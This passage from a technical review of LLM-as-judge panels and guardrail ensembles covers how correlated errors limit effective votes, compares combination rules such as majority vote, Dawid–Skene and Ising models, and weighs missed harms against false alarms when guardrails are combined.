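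The combination rule also mattered a lot. A majority vote of the three copies scored 67.4, no better than one copy. The any-flag rule, applied to each step, scored 80.2, almost the same as consolidation. The copies rarely flagged exactly the same steps, so majority vote discarded many correct findings. With any-flag, sensitivity rose from about 54% for one copy to 74%, while the false positive rate rose from about 7% to 13%. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging more steps. The prompt told each copy to leave out findings that were not specific enough, so a single call with a less strict prompt might have achieved some of the same gain.

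Asking Opus three times and combining its findings in the same way would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the choice of model. The calls alone would have cost about $237. Wang and colleagues leave a test of deliberation with matched computing power to future work. They also warn that deliberation is slow, because the copies speak in turn and the number of turns isn't known in advance. Deliberation averaged about 11 calls per solution.

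### Nine small models against the best of them

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, also gave the best single model extra samples. They tested models on answering questions, not judging answers. Nine models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, each answered 1,560 questions. All were multiple choice except for 120 school maths problems from GSM8K, which required a written solution. Each model answered these problems eight more times. Extra samples on the multiple-choice questions required no further runs, because one pass already gives the probability of each option.

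| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine models | 63.0% |
| Equal-weight average of the nine models' answer shares | 71.4% |
| Best single model (Qwen, 3 billion parameters) | 75.0% |
| Best single model, eight samples on GSM8K | 75.3% |
| Weighted average of the nine models' answer shares | 76.9% |

The weighted combination beat Qwen by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.6. When Qwen also got eight samples on the maths problems, the lead was 1.6 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 3.1. These leads differ slightly from the gaps in the table because the study averaged the results in two ways. The gain over the best member of the panel is real, if small, and it remained when Qwen got the extra samples, a control that most studies of panels leave out.

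The gain depended on learned weights. The method estimated each model's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, without using correct answers, and weighted the more reliable models more heavily. With equal weights, the nine models did worse than Qwen alone. They were 12 points behind with majority vote and nearly 4 points behind when the method kept each model's full spread of answers.

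The control also didn't equalise total computing power. On each maths problem, the nine models gave 72 samples between them and Qwen gave eight. The combination has to run all nine models on every question, so it used about seven times as much computing power per question as one call to Qwen, measured by active parameters.

Most of the gain came from the maths problems, where the combination beat Qwen by 20 points. These problems make up 7.7% of the questions, so they account for about 1.5 points of the overall lead. Maths was Qwen's weakest subject, and OLMo 2 1B, one of the weakest models overall, was the best of the nine at it. Sending maths problems to OLMo and everything else to Qwen might have achieved much of the gain with one call per question.

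### When equal accuracy is enough

A cheaper panel can be worth using even if it only matches a costly judge. The claim is then about cost, and many teams would find the same accuracy at a sixth of the price more useful than one more point of accuracy. A panel of open models may have other advantages. A team can run it on its own computers, and Wang and colleagues note that suppliers of closed models often restrict the use of their outputs for training other models.

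To claim equal accuracy, a team has to choose beforehand how much accuracy it would give up for the saving, and show that the interval for the difference stays within that margin. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large gap. Dooskin used this method for single judges, with a margin of 0.20 in kappa. Pro's kappa was 0.037 lower than Flash's, with an interval from 0.152 lower to 0.076 higher, so the two counted as equivalent. But Flash's own kappa was only 0.214, so a judge barely better than chance could also count as equivalent to Flash under that margin.

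The panel also has to be the cheapest way to reach that accuracy. In Lail and Markham's tests, eight calls to GPT-5.4 mini with a criterion matched eight calls to GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the cost. A team that compares its panel only with the more expensive judge would miss this single-model option.

A cost comparison should include the moderator's calls, retries after failures and the labels used to tune weights or prompts. Delay may matter more than money for a guardrail that holds up a user's message, and may hardly matter for a benchmark that runs overnight. The comparison should also give the date of its prices, since a price change can alter which option is cheaper without changing either one's accuracy.

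## How shared errors shrink a panel

A panel corrects a member's mistake only when enough other members avoid it. The classic argument for voting assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so nine of them can provide about as much information as two independent judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. In its simplest form, it assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority's accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. The number should be odd to avoid ties. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which applies the theorem to models that select papers for a review, notes that two models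 can't settle a disagreement by majority.

If three judges are each right on 80% of items and err independently, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. A majority of nine such judges would be right on 98.0%. But if the three judges always err on the same items, their majority is right on only 80%, the same as a single judge.

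Majority voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each right less than 50% of the time. If three are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A judge with 80% accuracy overall can easily be below 50% on one kind of item, and extra votes make the panel less accurate on those items.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure how far two judges share errors, a team marks each judge right or wrong on every item and counts the four combinations. Here are two invented judges on 100 items:

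| | Judge B wrong | Judge B right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Judge A right | 10 | 70 |

The error correlation, written φ (phi), is

φ = (both wrong × both right − only A wrong × only B wrong) / √(A wrong × A right × B wrong × B right)

which here is (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 600/1,600, or 0.375. Independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong on about 4 items, and φ would be 0. If they erred on exactly the same 20 items, φ would be 1.

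The effective number of votes turns the average φ of all the pairs in a panel into a number of independent judges. If v is the variance of one judge's errors, the average error of n independent judges has a variance of v/n. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, it is v × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal gives the formula used earlier for label errors, with φ in place of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

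With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18. At the same φ, more judges add very little:

| Judges | 3 | 5 | 9 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

If the errors of a panel's judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to at most 1/φ independent judges, however many it includes. At φ = 0.391, that limit is about 2.6. Halving φ to about 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, which is more than adding judges could achieve at 0.391.

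A higher effective vote count doesn't always mean a better panel. Li and colleagues note in their 32-judge study that the formula describes the variance of the raw errors exactly only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. Useless judges can also raise the count. A judge that picks labels at random shares no more errors with the others than chance would produce, so adding one to the nine judges would raise the panel from 2.18 to about 2.6 effective votes without adding any information.

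### Nine judges from seven families

The φ of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine judges from seven model families: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI datasets and used the majority of each item's 100 human labels as the reference. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the benchmark specifies which is correct.

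| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row estimates what the same judges would achieve if they erred independently. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of human disagreement and, within each level, counted how often each judge gave each label for each correct answer. A program then drew each judge's vote separately at random from those rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points below the simulated one (95% interval 19.5 to 24.1).

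The votes on single items show why. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently at their published error rates, those counts would have been about 29 and 0.04. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was correct on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge dissented, the panel was right on 63.1%. Unanimity is a useful sign, but a team that stopped checking unanimous verdicts would accept a wrong label in about one of every 11.

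Rewording the prompt, listing the labels in reverse order or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the MNLI panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Dropping one judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine possible cases. The largest improvement, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

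### Hard items and disputed labels

Hard items can shrink the gain from a panel even if the judges have no flaw in common, because the judges tend to be wrong on the same items. Suppose every judge is always right on an easy half of the items and right 60% of the time on a hard half, with independent errors on each item. Each judge is then 80% accurate overall. Any two are both wrong on 8% of items, so φ is (0.08 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.25, and nine judges count as three effective votes. Their majority is 86.7% accurate, compared with the 98.0% that the theorem gives for nine judges who are 80% accurate on every item.

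In the same example, accuracy can keep rising after the effective number of votes levels off. With 101 of these judges, the effective number of votes is 3.9, but the majority is about 99% accurate, because a large panel nearly always gets the right answer when each judge is 60% likely to. If each judge were instead 40% likely to be right on each hard item, the same panel would get nearly all of the hard items wrong. The share of items on which most judges are wrong therefore limits a large panel's accuracy.

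Kohli's simulation uses human disagreement as a proxy for difficulty, but an item that divides people may be easy for models, and one that people agree on may be hard for models. On MNLI, sorting items into three levels of disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. Even with ten levels, 66% to 87% of the gap remained across the three ChaosNLI datasets. A better measure of difficulty for models would probably explain more.

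Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, estimated question difficulty from the answers of 395 models to 27,842 questions. Before adjusting for difficulty, the median pair of models had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.498. After the adjustment, the median correlation between their remaining errors was −0.018. A test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small remaining dependence of 0.068, with an interval of 0.039 to 0.093.

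This method can attribute too many joint errors to difficulty, because if every model has learned the same error, they all fail the question and the adjustment counts it as hard. Using human disagreement can attribute too few, because it misses whatever is hard only for models. The share of joint errors due to ordinary difficulty probably lies between the two estimates. Zinner also tested models answering questions rather than acting as judges, and only about 4% of the pairs in the larger dataset had enough questions in common to compare.

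Disputed or wrong labels can also inflate the measured correlation, but they explain only part of it. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. When Kohli switched the labels on 28 items with tied human votes, the effective number of votes changed by at most 1.3%.

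### Code and product labels

Kohli's three main datasets all test similar kinds of inference from short texts. On RewardBench, all nine judges tended to favour the answer labelled A, which adds to their shared errors. Tests on other tasks have also found between two and three effective votes.

Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges from seven companies decide whether 3,241 programs were correct. The reference labels came from running each program against a full set of tests, so they did not depend on human judgment. The average φ was about 0.28, which gives 2.61 effective votes. The panel was right on 82.4% of programs, and its best member, GLM-5-Turbo, was right on 87.2%. Since 80.4% of the programs were correct, approving every one would have been only 2 points less accurate than the panel. The weakest member was right on 58.5%, so shared errors were not the panel's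 only problem.

Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of the tests. The panel's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, while its effective number of votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57. Replacing one vote can change the verdict only when the panel is split 4–3, which happened on 16% of programs. Accuracy on those programs rose by 11.2 points. An average over the whole dataset can hide a large benefit on close votes.

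In one case, the judges voted 4–3 to reject a correct program for counting the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. The program used the right formula, 18 × 10ⁿ⁻² for n above 1, but one of the judges supplied a mistaken derivation of its own. Running the tests overturned the verdict. Tests supply a different kind of evidence from a judge's reading of the code, while another language model may not. But this check had an advantage. It could never reject a correct program, because its tests were a subset of those that set the label. Used alone, it was right on 87.6% of programs, better than any version of the panel.

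A panel can outperform its best member even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, used 21 judge set-ups with an average φ of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but the gain over the best member also depends on how good that member is and which errors the others correct.

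### Eight reviewers and six remedies

Language models also share errors when they review scientific papers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, then compared their reviews with the original human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

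These figures count people, not independent votes, so they aren't on the same scale as Kohli's 2.18. They show that the panel was better than one reviewer, but by much less than its size suggests. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even with their reviews pooled, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

The researchers also ran the later stages of peer review, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair decides. The models changed their scores together, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but not closer to the human ratings. A panel can therefore look more certain after debate without being more accurate.

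Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. A team that reports lower correlation after such a change should also check accuracy, because reviewers can become more independent by making different mistakes.

The reference here is human opinion, so the main measure of missed weaknesses gives no credit for valid problems that only the models noticed. Newsroom America also reports that nine models acting as area chairs all disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews.

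### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Teams often choose judges from different companies, hoping their errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this with models answering multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

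Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one of three wrong options and 15% choose each of the others, two independent models would agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited in the study, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for each model's accuracy. A team that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get a panel with more shared errors than it expects.

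Kohli found that the three most correlated pairs of judges on MNLI each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven judges. The LLM judges that repeated Jev's errors in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also came from different companies.

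Model family still matters in some panels. In *SynthAVE*, the average φ was 0.53 for judges within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, too few to measure the effect of family well.

### Combination rules that allow for shared errors

Majority vote gives every judge the same weight and ignores the overlap in their errors. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 gives better judges more weight, without needing reference labels. It starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, and uses those rates to improve the guess, repeating until the results settle. It assumes that judges err independently given the correct label.

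Kohli compared this method with two that use reference labels. One weights each judge by its accuracy, and the other also takes account of the correlations between judges. Kohli calculated the weights on four fifths of the items and tested them on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative gained or lost compared with majority vote:

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
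|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Weights by accuracy | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Weights by correlation | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 |
| Best member (identified with reference labels) | −0.2 | +6.5 | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Kohli concludes that established, stable methods close at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Dawid–Skene reached that maximum on αNLI, where it gained 0.8 of a possible 7.6 points. Weighting by correlation closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on αNLI, so Kohli set it aside as unstable. MNLI was the only dataset where any method beat the panel's best member, and the largest lead was 0.6 points.

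However, this was a mild test of weighting by accuracy, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%. With weights proportional to those figures, any five judges outweigh the other four and any four outweigh any three, so the weights could change the verdict only on the 11 tied items. Weighting can do more when members differ widely in accuracy, as with the nine small models that Rozza and colleagues combined.

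In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues also estimate, without reference labels, the reliability of judges that compare pairs of answers. Their method ranks the answers and rates the judges at the same time, and it consistently beat plain averaging. The reliability ratings closely tracked how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. But judges that rarely contradict themselves can still share a bias, for example towards longer answers.

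Other methods model the shared errors directly. Suppose judges A and B are copies of one model with 75% accuracy, and judge C errs independently with 85% accuracy. Majority vote always follows the copies, so it is 75% accurate. The standard weight for an independent judge with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for each copy and 1.73 for C. The copies' combined weight of 2.20 still exceeds C's, so the weighted vote is also 75% accurate. A rule that recognises A and B as copies counts their weight once and follows C, which makes the panel 85% accurate, the same as C alone.

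*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a mixture of the answer's real quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for longer answers. It uses the correlations between judges' scores to separate links between particular pairs of judges from factors that the judges share more widely. For numerical scores, it assumes that the strongest shared factor is quality and gives more weight to the judges whose scores follow that factor most closely. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing combination methods, which would lower an error rate of 20% to 14.6% at best.

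CARE needs no reference labels, but it assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. If the judges respond more to length than to quality, the method may treat length as quality and favour the most biased judges. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard when this assumption is in doubt.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring magnets align. For a given correct label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

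exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ wⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. The number hⱼ captures that judge's tendency to vote yes, and wⱼₖ captures the extra tendency of judges j and k to vote yes together. The second sum runs over all pairs. In the fullest version, all these numbers can differ between items whose correct label is yes and items whose correct label is no.

The test used six judges and three yes-or-no tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct.

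| | Unlabelled items used for fitting | Majority vote | Weighted majority | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, separate links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2,500 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 3,000 | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 1,000 | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The gains of 7 or 8 points over weighted majority are far larger than those of Kohli's alternatives. The method also needs no reference labels, but it needs many items. Its fullest version requires 42 values of h and w for six judges and would require 90 for nine. The comparison covers only combination rules, so it doesn't show whether the panel beat its best member.

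These gains don't necessarily contradict Kohli's results, because the tasks and judges differ and Kohli tested neither CARE nor an Ising model. Kohli does argue that with about 2.2 effective votes, no weighting scheme has enough information to work with, and that CARE faces the same limit, but that argument doesn't cover every rule. Balasubramanian and colleagues give a theoretical case in which each judge votes yes on exactly half of the items whose correct label is yes and half of those whose correct label is no, so no judge alone is better than a coin toss. When the correct label is yes, the judges nearly all vote the same way, in either direction, and otherwise their votes scatter. Majority vote is useless here, but a rule based only on how strongly the judges agree becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. To find out whether real judges show a pattern this useful, a team has to run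 the new rule, majority vote and the best single judge on the same labelled items.

### Publishing the joint errors

A list of vendors doesn't show how much a panel's errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

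Average correlation isn't enough either. In both of these invented trios, every judge is 80% accurate and every pair has a φ of 0.375, which gives 1.71 effective votes:

| Items out of 100 | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Majority right | 70 | 90 |

The first panel is 10 points less accurate than any of its members. The second is 10 points more accurate than any of its members, and also more accurate than a panel of three independent judges, whose majority would be right on 89.6% of items.

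A team should therefore publish how many items fall under each combination of right and wrong verdicts. Three judges have eight combinations, which fit in a small table, but nine have 512, so it is more practical to publish a file with one row per item, listing the reference label and every judge's verdict. Readers can use this file to calculate φ for each pair, the number of items that all judges got wrong, and the accuracy of unanimous and split votes. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled after about 200 to 300 labelled items, so a team can check a planned panel for overlapping errors before it pays for a full run.

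## Missed harms and false alarms when guardrails are combined

A guardrail can pass a harmful item or block a harmless one. Adding more guardrails often makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common, and the rule for combining their decisions determines which. Accuracy counts both errors alike, so it can't show on its own whether several guardrails are better than one.

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two judges checked the same 400 responses for harm and agreed on 361 (90.25%). Meta's Llama Guard flagged 62 responses as unsafe. The other judge, based on a DeepSeek model, passed 26 of those and flagged 13 that Llama Guard had passed. A panel of these two judges would flag 75 responses if one flag were enough and 36 if both judges had to flag a response, so the choice of rule would roughly double the apparent amount of harm.

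### Three guardrails and 10,000 requests

Suppose three guardrails each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and err independently. Any-flag misses a harmful request only if all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so its sensitivity is 99.2%. It passes a harmless request only if all three pass it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so its false positive rate is 14.3%. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other rules, for 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful:

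| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guardrail | 80% | 5% | 20 | 495 | 94.9% |
| Any-flag | 99.2% | 14.3% | 1 | 1,412 | 85.9% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.7% | 10 | 72 | 99.2% |
| Unanimity | 51.2% | 0.01% | 49 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Block nothing | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

Blocking a request only when every guardrail flags it is the most accurate rule, although it misses nearly half of the harmful requests. Blocking nothing is more accurate than using the single guardrail or blocking whenever any guardrail flags a request. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so accuracy depends mostly on how rarely a rule blocks harmless requests.

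The accuracy ranking changes with the share of harmful requests. On a test set that is half harmful, any-flag would be 92.5% accurate and unanimity 75.6%. On that test set, 87% of the requests that any-flag blocks are harmful, compared with 6.6% among the 10,000 requests above. A team can include extra harmful items in its test set to measure sensitivity well, but it should report the rates of missed harms and false alarms separately and convert them into counts using the share of harmful requests it expects in use.

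Any-flag catches about 10 more harmful requests than majority vote but blocks 1,340 more harmless ones, or about 140 for each extra catch. That may be worthwhile if a missed request could help someone build a weapon, but probably not if the worst outcome is a rude reply. Youden's J, a common summary that subtracts the false positive rate from sensitivity, doesn't account for how serious a missed request is. It weights a percentage point of each rate equally, although here a point of sensitivity is one harmful request and a point of false positive rate is 99 harmless ones.

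Shared errors make all three rules perform more like the single guardrail. If the three guardrails give identical verdicts on a random 40% of items and err independently on the rest, their error correlation is 0.4, similar to the values that Kohli measured. Any-flag's sensitivity then falls from 99.2% to 91.5%. Majority vote blocks 241 harmless requests instead of 72, and unanimity blocks 199 instead of 1.

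A panel that blocks a request when any member flags it works best if its members miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones, because three false alarms on one request block only one request. A team should therefore calculate error correlation separately for harmful and harmless items. An effective number of votes calculated over all items together doesn't show whether the members share misses or false alarms.

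### Comparing at the same false positive rate

Many guardrails give each item a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. A panel that blocks any item flagged by at least one member has the same two effects. To find out whether the extra members help more than a lower threshold would, a team can adjust the single guardrail's threshold until it blocks the same share of harmless requests as the panel, and compare how much harm each catches.

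The next table does this for the three guardrails above. It assumes that a guardrail's scores for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 80% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate:

| | Panel's false positive rate | Panel's sensitivity | One guardrail's sensitivity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag, independent errors | 14.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |
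| Majority, independent errors | 0.7% | 89.6% | 51.7% |
| Unanimity, independent errors | 0.01% | 51.2% | 12.0% |
| Any-flag, 40% overlap | 10.6% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority, 40% overlap | 2.4% | 85.8% | 69.7% |
| Unanimity, 40% overlap | 2.0% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

When the guardrails' errors are independent, flagging content if any guardrail flags it catches 19 percentage points more harm than the original guardrail, but 12 of those points come from flagging more content. When the errors overlap by 40%, this rule's advantage at the same false positive rate is only 2.3 points, and requiring all guardrails to agree does worse than using one guardrail with a stricter threshold. Majority vote stays well ahead in both cases.

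A team can also raise the threshold at which each panel member flags a request until the panel's false positive rate falls to the single guardrail's 5%. Any-flag would then catch about 95% of harmful requests if the members' errors were independent and 86% with the overlap in errors, compared with 80% for the single guardrail. This comparison is more useful if the team has already decided how many blocked harmless requests it can accept.

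The team should set all thresholds on tuning items, then check that the two false positive rates still match on the test items. It should also choose the single guardrail that catches the most at the target rate, which may not be the most accurate one. If the team has no target rate, it can plot the single guardrail's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows its sensitivity at every false positive rate, and check whether the panel's result lies above it.

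Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, shows that similar summary scores can hide large differences between guardrails. Na compared a small classifier with guardrails that write out their reasoning before deciding. The classifier averaged 82.9 on F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct, and a reasoning guardrail averaged 82.1. Yet the classifier caught far more harm at a strict false positive rate. Na attributes this to the reasoning guardrail's scores clustering near 0 and 1. If a guardrail gives the top score to 3% of harmless requests, for example, no threshold can lower its false positive rate to 1% without letting everything through.

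### When a guardrail answers only yes or no

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. Because some commercial guardrails don't reveal a score, it reported only measures that work with yes-or-no verdicts: sensitivity, false positive rate and F1. Kang, Chen and colleagues also doubted that the probabilities inside other guardrails are accurate estimates of risk. Such inaccuracy matters less for the comparison described here, which only requires that more harmful items get higher scores.

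A team can often get a rough score from a yes-or-no guardrail by running it several times and counting the flags, provided the verdicts vary between runs. It can also write stricter and more lenient prompts or use a supplier's sensitivity settings. NVIDIA's Aegis, for example, comes in a permissive and a defensive version. In Kang and colleagues' tests on social media messages, the permissive version caught 49% of the harmful items and the defensive one 71%. If half the items were harmful, as the benchmark's design suggests, the published figures imply false positive rates of about 16% and 22%, respectively. A panel built from permissive guardrails should therefore have to beat the defensive version of each member.

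If the guardrail can't be adjusted, the team can still check whether the panel is better on both kinds of error. A panel that catches more harm and blocks no more harmless requests is better whatever the missing curve looks like. A panel that catches more but also blocks more harmless requests should at least beat random blocking. In the example, the single guardrail could reach any-flag's 14.3% false positive rate by randomly blocking about 10% of the requests it would otherwise pass, which would raise its sensitivity from 80% to 82%. A panel that can't beat this adds nothing, but beating it is weak evidence because almost any real threshold would do better than chance. The team should then report how many extra harmless requests the panel blocks for each extra harmful one it catches, so readers can judge whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

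A panel of yes-or-no guardrails has few possible thresholds (a panel of three can require one, two or three flags), so it is usually easier to adjust the single guardrail to match the panel than the reverse.

### Fourteen judges that approve too much

The study of feedback on student programs by Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore shows how the choice of rule works with real judges. Most of its 14 judges missed over three quarters of the invalid feedback, as described earlier, so a majority rarely formed against a bad item. Majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and a veto by any four judges caught 30.9%:

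| | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19.2% | not given |
| Veto by any four judges | 30.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 16.2% |
| Any one of the 14 judges | about 74% | up to 42% |

The last row follows from the counts of unanimous verdicts. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it. All 14 accepted the same 58% or so of the valid feedback. Some of the remaining 42% may have had a missing verdict and no objection, so 42% is an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

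Jain and colleagues present the veto as better than majority vote and better balanced than the individual judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught far more invalid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, with the study's usual 75 invalid, the veto would catch 23 and wrongly flag 42, while Gemini would catch 40 and wrongly flag 150, or about six extra false alarms for each extra catch. Neither is better on both kinds of error. A fair test would set the number of votes needed for a veto, probably two or three, so that the panel also flags about 16% of valid feedback.

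The researchers chose four votes because that gave the best estimate of what share of a model's feedback was valid. At that setting, the panel misses 52 invalid items and flags 42 valid ones in every 1,000, so the errors nearly cancel out in the estimate. A guardrail can't benefit from this, because blocking a harmless request doesn't undo the harm of passing a dangerous one.

The study's most accurate method, a regression, also estimates only the overall share of feedback that is valid, so it could not be used to decide which pieces to block. It uses human labels for some models' feedback to estimate each judge's two error rates, then corrects the share that the judges call valid. With labelled feedback from five models, it reduced the largest error in that share to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the four-vote veto.

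### Unanimous juries for database code

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested panels of LLM judges that decide whether to accept database queries written by language models. Fifteen open models first attempted 82 tasks, such as listing an online shop's customers or totalling its sales. The six models that wrote the most correct queries became the judges, and their 492 queries were the test items. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases.

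The researchers tried every possible jury of one to six judges. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct, so the paper's "unanimous" rule, like Grayzel's, is any-flag for bad items. The study describes the results mostly through charts, so the figures are approximate:

| Jury size | Number of juries | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | nearly 100% by the most lenient | over 60% by the most lenient |
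| 2 or 3 | 35 | just under 100% by the best | under about 60% by the best |
| 4 or 5 | 21 | fewer | few, and similar across juries |
| 6 | 1 | fewer still | fewer still |

The best single judges had a Youden's J of just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios were only slightly higher. Larger juries let through fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones, which left J roughly flat. Adding judges therefore seems mostly to make the jury stricter, with little improvement in its ability to tell correct queries from wrong ones.

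Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous juries of strong models over a single judge, because a wrong query can distort an analysis or a later decision without anyone noticing, while a rejected query only goes to a person for review. This is a reasonable argument for being strict, but it doesn't show that a jury is needed, since they didn't test a stricter prompt for a single judge or any voting rule other than unanimity. The judges were also good at writing queries, so the 492 items probably include few wrong ones, and the acceptance rate for wrong queries may rest on few cases.

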